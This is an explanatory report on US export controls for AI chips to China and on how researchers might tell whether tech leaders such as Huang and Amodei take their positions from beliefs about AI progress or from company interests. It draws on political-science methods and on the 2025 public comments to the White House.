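# What drives AI industry leaders' positions on compute and export controls

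## Chips, export controls and the companies that argue about them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The heads of the companies that make, buy and rent out those chips disagree about whether it should. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, argues for more sales to Chinese customers, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues against any. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI also have a stake, because their companies buy chips and build or rent data centres around the world.

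There are two common explanations for leaders' positions on compute and export controls. The belief explanation is that a leader's position follows from what they expect advanced AI to be able to do, and how soon. Someone who thinks that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) is a few years away will not want a rival state to have the hardware for it. The interest explanation is that the position follows from what the leader's company stands to gain or lose. Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so on this account Huang's and Amodei's views about the future of AI hardly matter.

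### What AI chips do and who makes them

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights, which mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built for computer graphics, can do thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The trained model also needs chips to calculate each answer, a stage called inference. Compute is the computing power used for training and inference, and compute governance means regulating AI through the supply, location or amount of compute.

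A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its processing speed and on memory that can feed the processor fast enough. Large training runs also need thousands of chips that can pass results to one another with little delay. Designers can adjust these properties separately, as Nvidia has done for the Chinese market. After the first controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, by slowing the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H20, which followed in late 2023, has fewer processing cores than the H100 on which Nvidia based it, but its fast memory suits it to inference.

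The amount of compute matters because a model's performance improves predictably as its size, training data and compute grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Many leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, expect this pattern to continue. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if it does, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years.

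Very few firms can supply the hardware, and a country that wants to do without them has to replace nearly the whole supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the circuits. Google and Amazon also design AI chips but depend on much the same manufacturing chain. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, regards chipmaking equipment as the foundation of the supply chain. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he counted five companies that produce the vast majority of the advanced equipment: ASML, the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also covers their suppliers,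 such as Cymer, an American maker of the light sources inside lithography machines.

Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Colin Kahl estimated in Foreign Affairs that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the global total, and put the Chinese share at around 10 percent.

It also gives the United States legal reach over chips that no American company designed or made. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers chips made abroad with American technology. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC. According to McGuire, the Biden administration then extended it from Huawei to all of China for certain types of chip.

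### How an export licence works

An export control is a government rule that bans, or requires a licence for, the transfer of a product or technology to foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the US controls on AI chips. It keeps a list of controlled products and a separate Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a risk. A company that wants to sell a chip abroad has to check whether the chip is on the product list, then whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use means it needs a licence.

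Since October 2023, export controls on AI chips have depended largely on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs just under 2,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of about 15,800. The H20 performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,370. The 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800 and another at 2,400 for chips above a certain performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip. The H20 was just under the lower threshold. Companies can work out from such thresholds exactly how good a chip they may still sell, and the Congressional Research Service notes that both Nvidia and its rival AMD calibrated products for China accordingly.

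When the rules require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgment. BIS can also attach conditions. For the H200, for example, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) lists conditions that include a cap on exports to China at 50% of the volume sold to US customers, checks on the customer to prevent military use, and a payment to the US government of 25% of the price. Some commentators consider the payment an illegal fee for a licence.

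This gives officials considerable discretion and makes lobbying worthwhile, because a change in review policy can open or close a market without a new law. But a licence does not guarantee a sale. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, Nvidia told the US securities regulator in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of H200 products that Washington had already licensed.

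Until late 2026 the rules had a large gap. They covered shipments of chips, but a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. McGuire said that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. The Biden administration had placed some restrictions on such rentals just before it left office, but the Trump administration withdrew them.

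BIS moved to close the gap in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at a total of 12,000,000 TPP across a data centre or a linked group of them, or about 760 H200s, which is a small cluster for a frontier developer. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

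### US measures, October 2022 to November 2026

The dates up to September 2025 come mainly from the Congressional Research Service, with Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) for the first entry.

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for sales of certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and limits the help that "U.S. persons" may give some Chinese chip plants.
- October 2023: BIS adds the tests of processing performance and density, which catch Nvidia's A800 and H800.
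- December 2024: BIS controls high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorts countries into three tiers.
- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a licence for sales of the H20 to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves the H20 and AMD's MI308 for China, on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds.
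- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspends the change in November; BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, its second-best AI chip according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), to China; conditional approval follows about a month later.
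- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe this as a long expansion of controls "in fits and starts". McGuire, speaking before the November rule, called the second Trump administration's part of it incoherent. Both descriptions fit the list reasonably well. The administration blocked the H20, approved it four months later and then approved a much stronger chip.

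The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout because an executive order now prescribes these terms in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The phrase therefore covers ordinary AI chips, and its use is not evidence that the drafters expect superintelligence in the sense relevant to the belief explanation.

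### Do strict controls depend on superintelligence?

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, gives the clearest account of how a forecast about AI might lead to a position on chips. Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems in the US government. They begin with three uncertainties. AI may progress to superintelligence, or it may remain "bounded and jagged" (very strong at some tasks, weak at others and subject to limits for a long period). Rivals may find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy. China may be racing for the frontier, or content to imitate and to spread cheaper systems. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman work out what American policy should be in each.

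Chip controls matter most in the first scenario, where superintelligence is within reach, copying is hard and China is racing, because a narrow lead could become a lasting one. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington work with allies to tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" at every layer of the semiconductor supply chain. If superintelligence is coming but copying is easy, the value of controls depends on why it is easy. They would be nearly useless if China had its own supply of equally good chips, but could still help buy time if the cause were stolen models or the quick spread of know-how.

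Sullivan and Feldman's case for export controls does not depend entirely on superintelligence. In their fifth world, where AI is bounded, China races and copying is hard, they still call controls valuable for slowing China, provided that the controls do not get in the way of selling American systems elsewhere. They see little benefit, and in extreme cases some harm, only where AI is bounded and copying is easy, since China could then replicate American technology and compete with it abroad. If superintelligence is near, the strictest controls are reasonable, and a plateau lowers the stakes, but the argument depends nearly as much on how hard it is to catch up as on when superintelligence arrives.

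Sullivan is not a neutral party, since he helped run the policy in question and told the New York Times that the decision to sell the H200 was "nuts". The framework is still useful because people who disagree with him can use it to specify where they think he is wrong.

In a February 2026 commentary, Brookings, a research institute in Washington, accepts that a chip blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and only American chips could get there. It rejects that premise, arguing that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", that different companies' models have become hard to tell apart, and that future gains will come from useful applications such as coding tools. In that case, strict controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors. Brookings also doubts that the controls work, because DeepSeek and Alibaba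 produced very capable models despite them and the Chinese developer Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips.

The claim of a plateau is now out of date. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best frontier-model score of 0.5% in spring 2026 and a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that September.

Rapid progress on tests does not prove that superintelligence is near, and it does not refute the other Brookings arguments, particularly the one about Zhipu. If Chinese developers can reach similar results on Chinese chips, copying is easier than supporters of controls assume. McGuire's answer on DeepSeek was that the controls have more effect over time, because each generation of models needs more compute than the last. He added that Chinese companies themselves complain of a compute shortage. His host,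 Sebastian Mallaby, had supported the policy in 2022 but now doubted it. Mallaby thought the American lead was down to three to six months, and that such a short lead might matter less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. Neither man could settle the matter, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best products.

According to McGuire, the officials behind the first rules were betting that scaling would continue. Those rules came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and predate the 2023 and 2025 rules that Brookings ties to expectations of superintelligence. Some of the officials were fully convinced that scaling would continue, while others, including McGuire, thought it only a strong possibility. They agreed on the controls despite their different forecasts because they expected the policy to be worthwhile "no matter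 what".

### Eight leaders, two explanations

Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024) draws on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and analysts to sort opinion on AI exports into camps. Control, which would keep the best chips and models among close allies, appealed most to national security officials and to analysts who forecast dramatic gains in the near future. Diffusion, which would spread American technology quickly to shut out competitors, was supported mainly by US business interests, but also by analysts who expect powerful AI to come later and more gradually. A third group wanted to use exports as a bargaining tool. Support for diffusion thus reflects both commercial interest and beliefs about AI progress. Winter-Levy calls some of the business opposition to controls self-serving, but also sets out economic reasoning that people with no commercial stake find persuasive.

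Applying either explanation to an individual requires knowing what he expects, but the leaders' public statements are hard to compare because they describe different kinds of AI. At Stanford University in March 2024, Huang predicted when AI would pass the tests people take, adding that by other definitions the goal may be much further off. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, was talking about AI smarter than the smartest human when he spoke to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in April 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote about "superintelligence" in his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gave CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2025 a range of dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei prefers the term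 "powerful AI", meaning systems more capable than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields.

The other three named no year. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came closest in his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that he would not believe anyone's announcement of AGI until he saw much faster economic growth. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to his staff that June about AI agents and office jobs but did not mention superintelligence.

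The predictions in the table follow from two rules. If belief drives their positions, leaders who expect very powerful AI sooner should want stricter controls. If interest does, leaders should support controls that help their companies and oppose those that hurt them. Controls hurt companies that could sell chips to China and help companies that buy scarce chips and compete with Chinese developers. Controls that extend to third countries hurt companies that rent out computing power abroad or want to build there.

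| Leader | How soon very powerful AI will come | Chips | Exposure to China | Belief predicts | Interest predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang (Nvidia) | March 2024: five years to pass human tests, perhaps far longer by other definitions | Sells | Direct: chip sales, in a market he has put at $50 billion | Looser controls | Looser controls |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | January 2026: possibly one to two years | Buys, mostly by renting | No service there; Chinese developers are competitors | Strict controls | Strict controls |
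| Altman (OpenAI) | September 2024: possibly "a few thousand days" | Buys, mostly by renting | No service there; Chinese developers are competitors | Strict controls, in third countries too | Strict for China, loose for countries that could host its data centres |
| Hassabis (Google) | April 2025: five to ten years | Both: designs its own, buys Nvidia's, rents out both | Chinese customers of its cloud; Chinese advertisers | Fairly strict controls | Loose rules for cloud services; little to lose from limits on Nvidia |
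| Nadella (Microsoft) | February 2025: no date; sceptical of claims to have reached AGI | Both: buys Nvidia's, designs some, rents out both | Software and cloud business in China; Chinese cloud customers elsewhere | Looser controls | Loose rules for third countries; priority for US buyers when chips are scarce |
| Jassy (Amazon) | June 2025: no date; fewer office jobs within a few years | Both: designs its own, buys Nvidia's, rents out both | Cloud business in China; Chinese merchants on its marketplace | Weak prediction, towards looser controls | Much the same as for Microsoft |
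| Zuckerberg (Meta) | July 2025: superintelligence "now in sight" | Buys; designs some for its own use | Chinese advertisers, though China blocks its apps | Strict controls | Little at stake in chip sales; opposition to limits on publishing model weights |
| Musk (xAI) | April 2024: within two years | Buys | Factory and car sales of Tesla, which he also runs | Strict controls | Strict for xAI's sake, quiet for Tesla's |

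The evidence is stronger for some of these cells than for others. Statements from 2024 may no longer describe what Huang, Altman or Musk thinks, and a chief executive who talks about superintelligence may be addressing investors. The belief column also omits Sullivan and Feldman's second question, whether China can catch up anyway, because most of the eight have said less about that than about dates.

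The rows where the last two columns differ are useful because a leader's actual position on a specific rule could count for one explanation and against the other. Nadella's reluctance to forecast AGI should make him relaxed about Nvidia's sales to China, but Microsoft competes with Chinese customers for the same scarce hardware. Altman's expectations would justify keeping large data centres close to home, but Sullivan and Feldman observe that some American labs would prefer to build abroad, where energy is cheaper, rules are looser and capital is available. According to Winter-Levy, Microsoft already had a major deal with the Emirati company G42 by 2024.

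Beliefs and commercial interests both predict that Huang and Amodei, the two men who dominate the public argument, will take the positions they do, with Huang for chip sales to China and Amodei against them. Huang thinks human-like AI is an uncertain distance away and that a ban would only speed up China's own chip industry, and he runs the company with the most to sell there. Amodei thinks powerful AI may be very close and that China will need many years to make comparable chips, whether or not American companies sell to it. His company benefits from export controls. Sullivan and Feldman point out that the controls have raised the value of American firms by constraining their strongest competitors, and McGuire adds that every US developer is short of compute, so a chip that goes to China is one that an American company could have used.

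## How researchers tell belief from interest

Belief and interest both predict the positions that Huang and Amodei hold on chip sales, so more speeches from either man will not show which explanation is right. Cases where belief and interest predict different positions are more informative. Even then, researchers have to infer what the leader or company wanted, because they cannot observe it directly.

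Political scientists were trying to separate belief from interest long before the debate over AI chips, mostly in research on war, trade and the welfare state. *A Strategic-Choice Approach* (Lake and Powell, 1999) recommends changing one thing at a time, holding an actor's goals fixed while varying the circumstances, or the reverse. This requires some initial idea of the goals. The evidence for them comes from stated positions (what a leader or company says in essays, interviews, testimony and official comments) and revealed positions (what they do through lobbying, sales, investments, memberships and refusals). Actions can mislead just as statements can, so researchers can't assume that the revealed position is the sincere one.

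### What a company wants and what it asks for

Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, separates preferences from strategies. An actor's preferences are its ranking of the possible outcomes, and its strategy is how it tries to get as close as possible to the outcome it ranks highest, given what others are likely to do.

His example is a firm that wants protection from imports. A quota is worth 2 to the firm, a tariff 1 and no protection 0. The government prefers free trade but dislikes refusing its constituents, so it will grant a request for a tariff but not for a quota. The firm therefore asks for a tariff and gets it. Someone who saw only the request and the result would wrongly conclude that the firm prefers tariffs to quotas and that the government prefers tariffs to free trade. Similarly, a chip company that asks for case-by-case review of its licences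 may want no licensing at all.

Frieden describes three ways to establish preferences. The easiest is to assume them, as economists do when they suppose that firms maximise profit. This works well enough for behaviour in markets, but international politics involves many more issues and kinds of actor, and Frieden warns that calling an assumption reasonable tends to hide the argument for it. The problem is worse for chip exports, because anyone who assumes that Nvidia or Anthropic wants only profit has already chosen the interest explanation. The assumption also leaves open which profit the company wants. Nvidia might want Chinese revenue next quarter or a long-term hold on Chinese developers, and these goals could lead it to different positions on the same rule.

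A researcher can instead infer actors' preferences from what they say and do. But behaviour reflects circumstances as well as preferences. German leaders in the 1930s made many offers of peace, and a scholar who took these at face value would conclude that Germany was content with its borders. The inference can also be circular. If the only evidence that Amodei fears a Chinese lead in AI is that he opposes chip sales, the fear cannot explain his opposition. Frieden thinks private material from archives and interviews is often more accurate, though few outsiders have seen any from AI companies. The official comments that AI developers sent to the White House in 2025 are easy to compare, but the companies wrote them to influence the reader.

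Frieden prefers to deduce preferences from theory. The researcher starts with something measurable, such as a firm's profitability, and applies a theory that links it to a preference, for example that less profitable firms want more protection. The researcher can then predict the firm's preference before the firm has said anything. The interest predictions for the eight leaders are deduced this way from what each company sells, buys and rents out.

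A deduced preference is only as reliable as the theory behind it, however, and theories conflict. In one theory of trade, owners of capital in a capital-rich country favour free trade whatever their industry, while in another, those whose industries compete with imports want protection. On new subjects there may be no tested theory, and the analyst has to build one by analogy. For example, what Google should want from a limit on Nvidia's exports depends on whether the analyst sees Google mainly as a rival chip designer, a customer of Nvidia or a company that rents out data-centre capacity.

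Frieden also warns against assuming that whoever gained from a policy caused it. American AI developers have gained from the chip controls, but the officials behind the first rules acted on their own expectation that AI would keep improving with scale. The gain gives developers a reason to support controls today, but it does not show that they brought the controls about or would oppose them if the gain disappeared.

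### Support for the lesser evil

A company may also back a policy only because it expects something worse. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call this an "induced" or "strategic" preference. In their example, policy options lie along a line, with one group favouring the left end and another the right. If the only two options under serious discussion are on the right, the left-hand group will support the one closer to the left and may well win. Anyone who studied only the final vote would think the group powerful and satisfied, when it had already lost the more important contest over which options were discussed.

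Hacker and Pierson study the Social Security Act of 1935, which created old-age insurance in the United States and led the states to set up unemployment insurance. Some historians have argued that business helped shape the law, and a few prominent employers did support it. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who sat on the government's advisory council, estimated that about 5 percent of employers favoured anything similar. Hacker and Pierson find that even many of these supporters thought some law was inevitable and hoped to make it bearable. Employers made three visible attempts to change specific features of the bill, including one to exempt firms with their own pension plans, and all three failed.

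The best evidence is a private remark. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, told a group of prominent employers that members of the Commerce Department's business council almost unanimously thought they should oppose unemployment insurance, but were disposed "to support something which they themselves don't believe in". He added that he would not want anyone to repeat this.

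Peter Swenson, another scholar of the period, argues instead that reformers designed the Social Security law so that business would come to accept it, and that its later acceptance is evidence of business influence. Employers' attitudes did soften. In a 1939 *Fortune* survey, only 17.3 percent of executives wanted to repeal Social Security, although most wanted to modify it. Hacker and Pierson reply that firms could have accepted the law because repeal was hopeless, because they had managed to soften it in practice, or because they had honestly changed their minds. None of these explanations would show that reformers wrote the law to please business.

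David Broockman's *The "Problem of Preferences"* (2012) uses the passage of Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, to illustrate how business groups' misleading statements about their own preferences can bias both documentary and statistical research.

A company's support for a chip control is better evidence of what it wants if the company voiced it when the rule had little chance of being adopted than if it waited until the rule was coming anyway. A chip company that accepts an unwelcome condition, such as the 15% payment attached to H20 sales in August 2025, has shown only that it prefers paying to losing the sales. Companies may also exaggerate their opposition, calling a moderate rule ruinous in the hope of getting a mild one.

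### How much a piece of evidence counts

Process tracing is a method for testing explanations within a single case. The researcher works out what each explanation implies about the order of events, the arguments people used and the documents they left, and then looks for those traces.

In political science, a hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if a hypothesis is true. If a leader's forecast led him to support controls, he must have held the forecast first. Evidence that he called for controls the year before he became worried about superintelligence would seriously weaken the belief explanation. Passing the test proves little, because a leader who cared only about his company could also have made an early forecast.

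Other evidence, called a smoking gun, nearly proves a hypothesis because it would be very surprising if the hypothesis were false. Lund's remark comes close, since it is hard to see why he would have said it in confidence if the employers had been enthusiastic. The absence of a smoking gun is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most executives do not say such things in front of someone taking notes.

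Most evidence lies somewhere between these extremes, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. Start with the odds of one explanation against the other, then multiply them by the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if belief is right ÷ probability if interest is right)

Suppose a hypothetical chief executive gives a speech in favour of export controls, and that belief and interest are the only two explanations and were equally likely before the speech. In this made-up example, the chance of such a speech is 0.9 if belief drives him and 0.7 if interest does, since controls also help his company. The speech is about 1.29 times as likely under belief, so it raises the probability of that explanation from 50% to 56%.

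Now suppose that, instead of giving a speech, the leader does something that loses the company money, customers or allies, such as turning away a large customer. Many sincere believers would not go that far, so the probability that he does it if he is sincere is only 0.6. If he cares only about the company's gain, the probability is 0.15, because few such leaders would do it. The ratio is 4, which raises the probability that he is sincere from 50% to 80%. The act is much better evidence than the speech, even though a sincere believer is less likely to perform it.

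The result depends on the act harming the company as much as it appears to. Turning away a customer might please a government department that buys the company's products, or help the company recruit researchers. If those benefits raise the probability that a company acting from interest would turn the customer away from 0.15 to 0.4, the probability of belief given the act is only 60%.

Researchers can multiply the ratios for different speeches and acts only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the explanation. Ten independent speeches, each with a ratio of 1.29, would raise the probability of the belief explanation from 50% to over 92%. But a chief executive who has given a speech once will probably give it again whatever his motive, so the later speeches add almost nothing. The researcher therefore needs the probability of each new piece of evidence given the explanation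 and all the evidence already counted. A refusal to sell and the speech that announces it are nearly one event, so multiplying their ratios would count that event twice.

### A survey of technology founders

Researchers can avoid relying on public statements by questioning business leaders confidentially and varying whether the question puts the leaders' own interests at stake. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) did this with technology entrepreneurs in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They expected the entrepreneurs' views to come partly from predispositions, meaning lasting values and attitudes that also influence which industry a person joins.

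Broockman and colleagues drew their sample from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They used small pilot surveys to form hypotheses, which they registered in advance. In February 2017 they approached a separate group of 4,245 founders and chief executives. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and dropped 88 respondents who were neither US citizens nor residents, leaving 603. For comparison they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

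The founders held an unusual combination of views. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 82% favoured universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. When Broockman and colleagues offered four combinations of tax and regulation, 60% of the founders chose to tax the wealthy for social programmes and regulate business lightly. Only 35% of Democratic donors and 30% of millionaires among the public chose that combination.

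Technology founders have an obvious interest in light regulation, so the researchers tested whether they held the same attitude toward industries where they had no such interest. They asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93% thought Uber's increases were fair and 96% thought the florists' were. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists' increases were unfair. Since founders have nothing to gain from higher flower prices, their answer suggests a general view of markets.

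The results of a second experiment are less clear. Respondents rated, on a four-point scale, how much they agreed that government regulation of business in general, technology, banks or drug companies does more harm than good. When the claim named technology, agreement rose by 0.28 points among founders and 0.46 among Democratic donors, so the founders were not unusually protective of their own industry. When it named banks, agreement fell by 0.50 points among founders but only 0.20 among ordinary Democrats, so the founders' dislike of regulation varied by industry.

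Broockman and colleagues also compared views on regulating three technology products with views on regulating three other industries, including oil and gas. On a scale from 0 to 1, founders opposed regulation of the other industries by 0.083 more than the Democratic groups did. The gap was 0.012 wider for technology products, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers added this test at a reviewer's suggestion and had not registered it in advance.

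A later survey of Stanford students supported the same conclusion. Computer science students already shared many of the founders' views, while biology students did not. The students had no companies to protect yet, although some were presumably thinking about their future careers. Broockman and colleagues conclude that predispositions explain part of the founders' opposition to regulation in addition to economic interest, which they do not claim to have ruled out.

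These results probably don't apply directly to Huang or Amodei. The survey covered free trade, which 87% of the founders supported, but not export controls. The typical respondent ran a company with around 100 employees. A general liking for markets is also different from a forecast about superintelligence. There may be no comparable test of AI and chip executives.

Such a test would be hard to run. Eight chief executives are too few for statistical analysis, so researchers would need to survey directors, policy staff and senior scientists from many companies. They would have to promise these people anonymity, even though their job titles nearly identify them. They would also need to define one kind of AI carefully, ask every participant when they expect it, and record each person's shareholding separately from each company's business in China.

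Researchers could adapt the design of the Uber experiment by asking half the respondents to judge a control that would cost their own company money, and the other half to judge one with the same security benefit that would cost another industry money. A second experiment could ask some people to suppose that superintelligence is two years away and others to suppose that it is twenty. People who agree with the executives' forecasts but own no stock would make a useful comparison group, as would graduates who have accepted a job in the industry but not started it. A survey would record only what people say when their answer has no consequences for them, so researchers would have to check the results against lobbying records.

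### Beliefs that suit the believer

A person's interests can also influence what they believe. A motivated belief is one that a person holds sincerely, but partly because it suits them.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed experiments in which pairs of participants received the same file on a real lawsuit over a road accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each could earn a bonus for accurately predicting the judge's award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants, although the bonus gave both a reason to be objective, and pairs whose predictions were far apart often failed to settle. When participants read the file before learning their side, their predictions were closer and more of them settled, because the bias came largely from reading the evidence with a side already in mind.

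In *Mindful Economics* (2016), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argue that a belief can be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. It may comfort people, keep them motivated or make them more persuasive. People therefore give up some accuracy for these benefits, for instance by avoiding unwelcome information or explaining it away.

This could apply to both sides of the chip debate. If Huang believes that a ban would only speed up China's chip industry, he can see selling there as a service to the United States as well as to Nvidia. Amodei can see rules that hold back his competitors as a matter of safety if he believes that China must not reach powerful AI first. In each case, the overlap between belief and business interest does not show that the belief is motivated or wrong.

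Motivated belief makes several of the earlier tests less decisive. A leader who sincerely believes something convenient will say it in private too, so an internal memo may prove that he means it without showing why he believes it. He may even lose money acting on the belief, which is good evidence against pure calculation but doesn't show where the belief came from. Lake and Powell concede that their method works least well when actors and their circumstances shape each other, because researchers can then no longer vary one while holding the other constant.

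Beliefs can also shape financial interests. Someone who expects powerful AI soon is more likely to found an AI company, and so acquires a financial stake that matches a view they already held. Leaders' statements from before they had a stake are therefore especially valuable evidence, because the stake cannot have caused a belief that came before it, though it may help sustain that belief.

### Four comparisons

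Although no single statement or act will separate the two explanations completely, some comparisons can still make one of them more likely.

Leaders with similar beliefs may have different interests. Musk and Amodei have forecast similarly short AI timelines, but Musk has Tesla's business in China to protect and Amodei has nothing comparable. If both men campaigned for strict controls, that would favour the belief explanation. If Musk kept quiet, that would favour the interest explanation, but only weakly, because silence has many possible causes and the two men made their forecasts nearly two years apart.

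Comparing companies that have similar interests but leaders with different beliefs can help separate belief from interest. Google and Microsoft are in much the same position, since both design, buy and rent out chips, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, has given dates for AGI and Microsoft's Satya Nadella has not. If beliefs drive company positions, Google should want stricter rules than Microsoft, but if interests do, the two should want much the same rules. Hassabis does not run Google itself, however, so the company's position may reflect someone else's expectations.

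A change of leader, such as Nvidia's move to an interim chief executive in November 2026, leaves a company's products, customers and shareholders the same at first. A sharp change of position would then suggest that the previous leader's beliefs had mattered, provided that the rules and the market had not also changed. An unchanged position is weaker evidence for interest than it seems, because boards tend to pick successors who agree with the existing strategy and a temporary leader has little reason to overturn it.

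A government can change who bears the cost of a control faster than a leader is likely to change his mind about AI. The remote-access rule of November 2026 shifted costs onto cloud companies. Suppose a cloud company had supported limits on chip sales on the grounds that Chinese developers should not have the computing power, then opposed limits on renting it to them. Interest would be the more natural explanation, unless the company had already argued that rented chips are safer because an American firm can switch them off. If a leader pushed back his forecast for superintelligence soon after a control began to cost his company money, researchers would have some reason to suspect a motivated belief.

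## What companies told the White House in 2025

An executive order of 23 January 2025 called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain, with replies due by 15 March. This makes companies' positions easier to compare, because those that replied were answering the same question at about the same time. Two chip decisions were open at that point. The new administration had not said whether it would keep the Diffusion Rule, issued in January, and Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence.

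The law firm Mintz (2025) reported an early count of 8,755 comments. The official archive, published on 24 April, contains 10,068. It is hosted by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. NITRD says officials removed duplicates and irrelevant replies, and tried to remove proprietary or copyrighted material and sensitive personal information. The archive therefore records what companies were willing to say in public, and would omit any confidential sales forecasts they sent.

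### How a Harvard study sorted the comments

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper that has not been through formal review, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and had a language model classify every comment in the archive. Sixteen of the 45 came from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

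The model assigned each comment up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. In a trial, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned the same type of organisation about 99% of the time and the same worldview about 85%. The researchers chose Gemini for the full archive because it cost less, and corrected a few errors by hand. They discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society", a category that included private individuals, governments, trade associations and firms such as JPMorgan Chase.

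Nearly all the technology companies wanted American leadership in AI and light regulation, but they differed on how to achieve them. Carvão and colleagues describe OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, while IBM and Microsoft put more weight on public trust and voluntary standards. Venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly. Among the companies, Anthropic was the main exception, asking for safety requirements. Civil society groups wrote more about rights, accountability and copyright, and many individuals objected to generative AI altogether.

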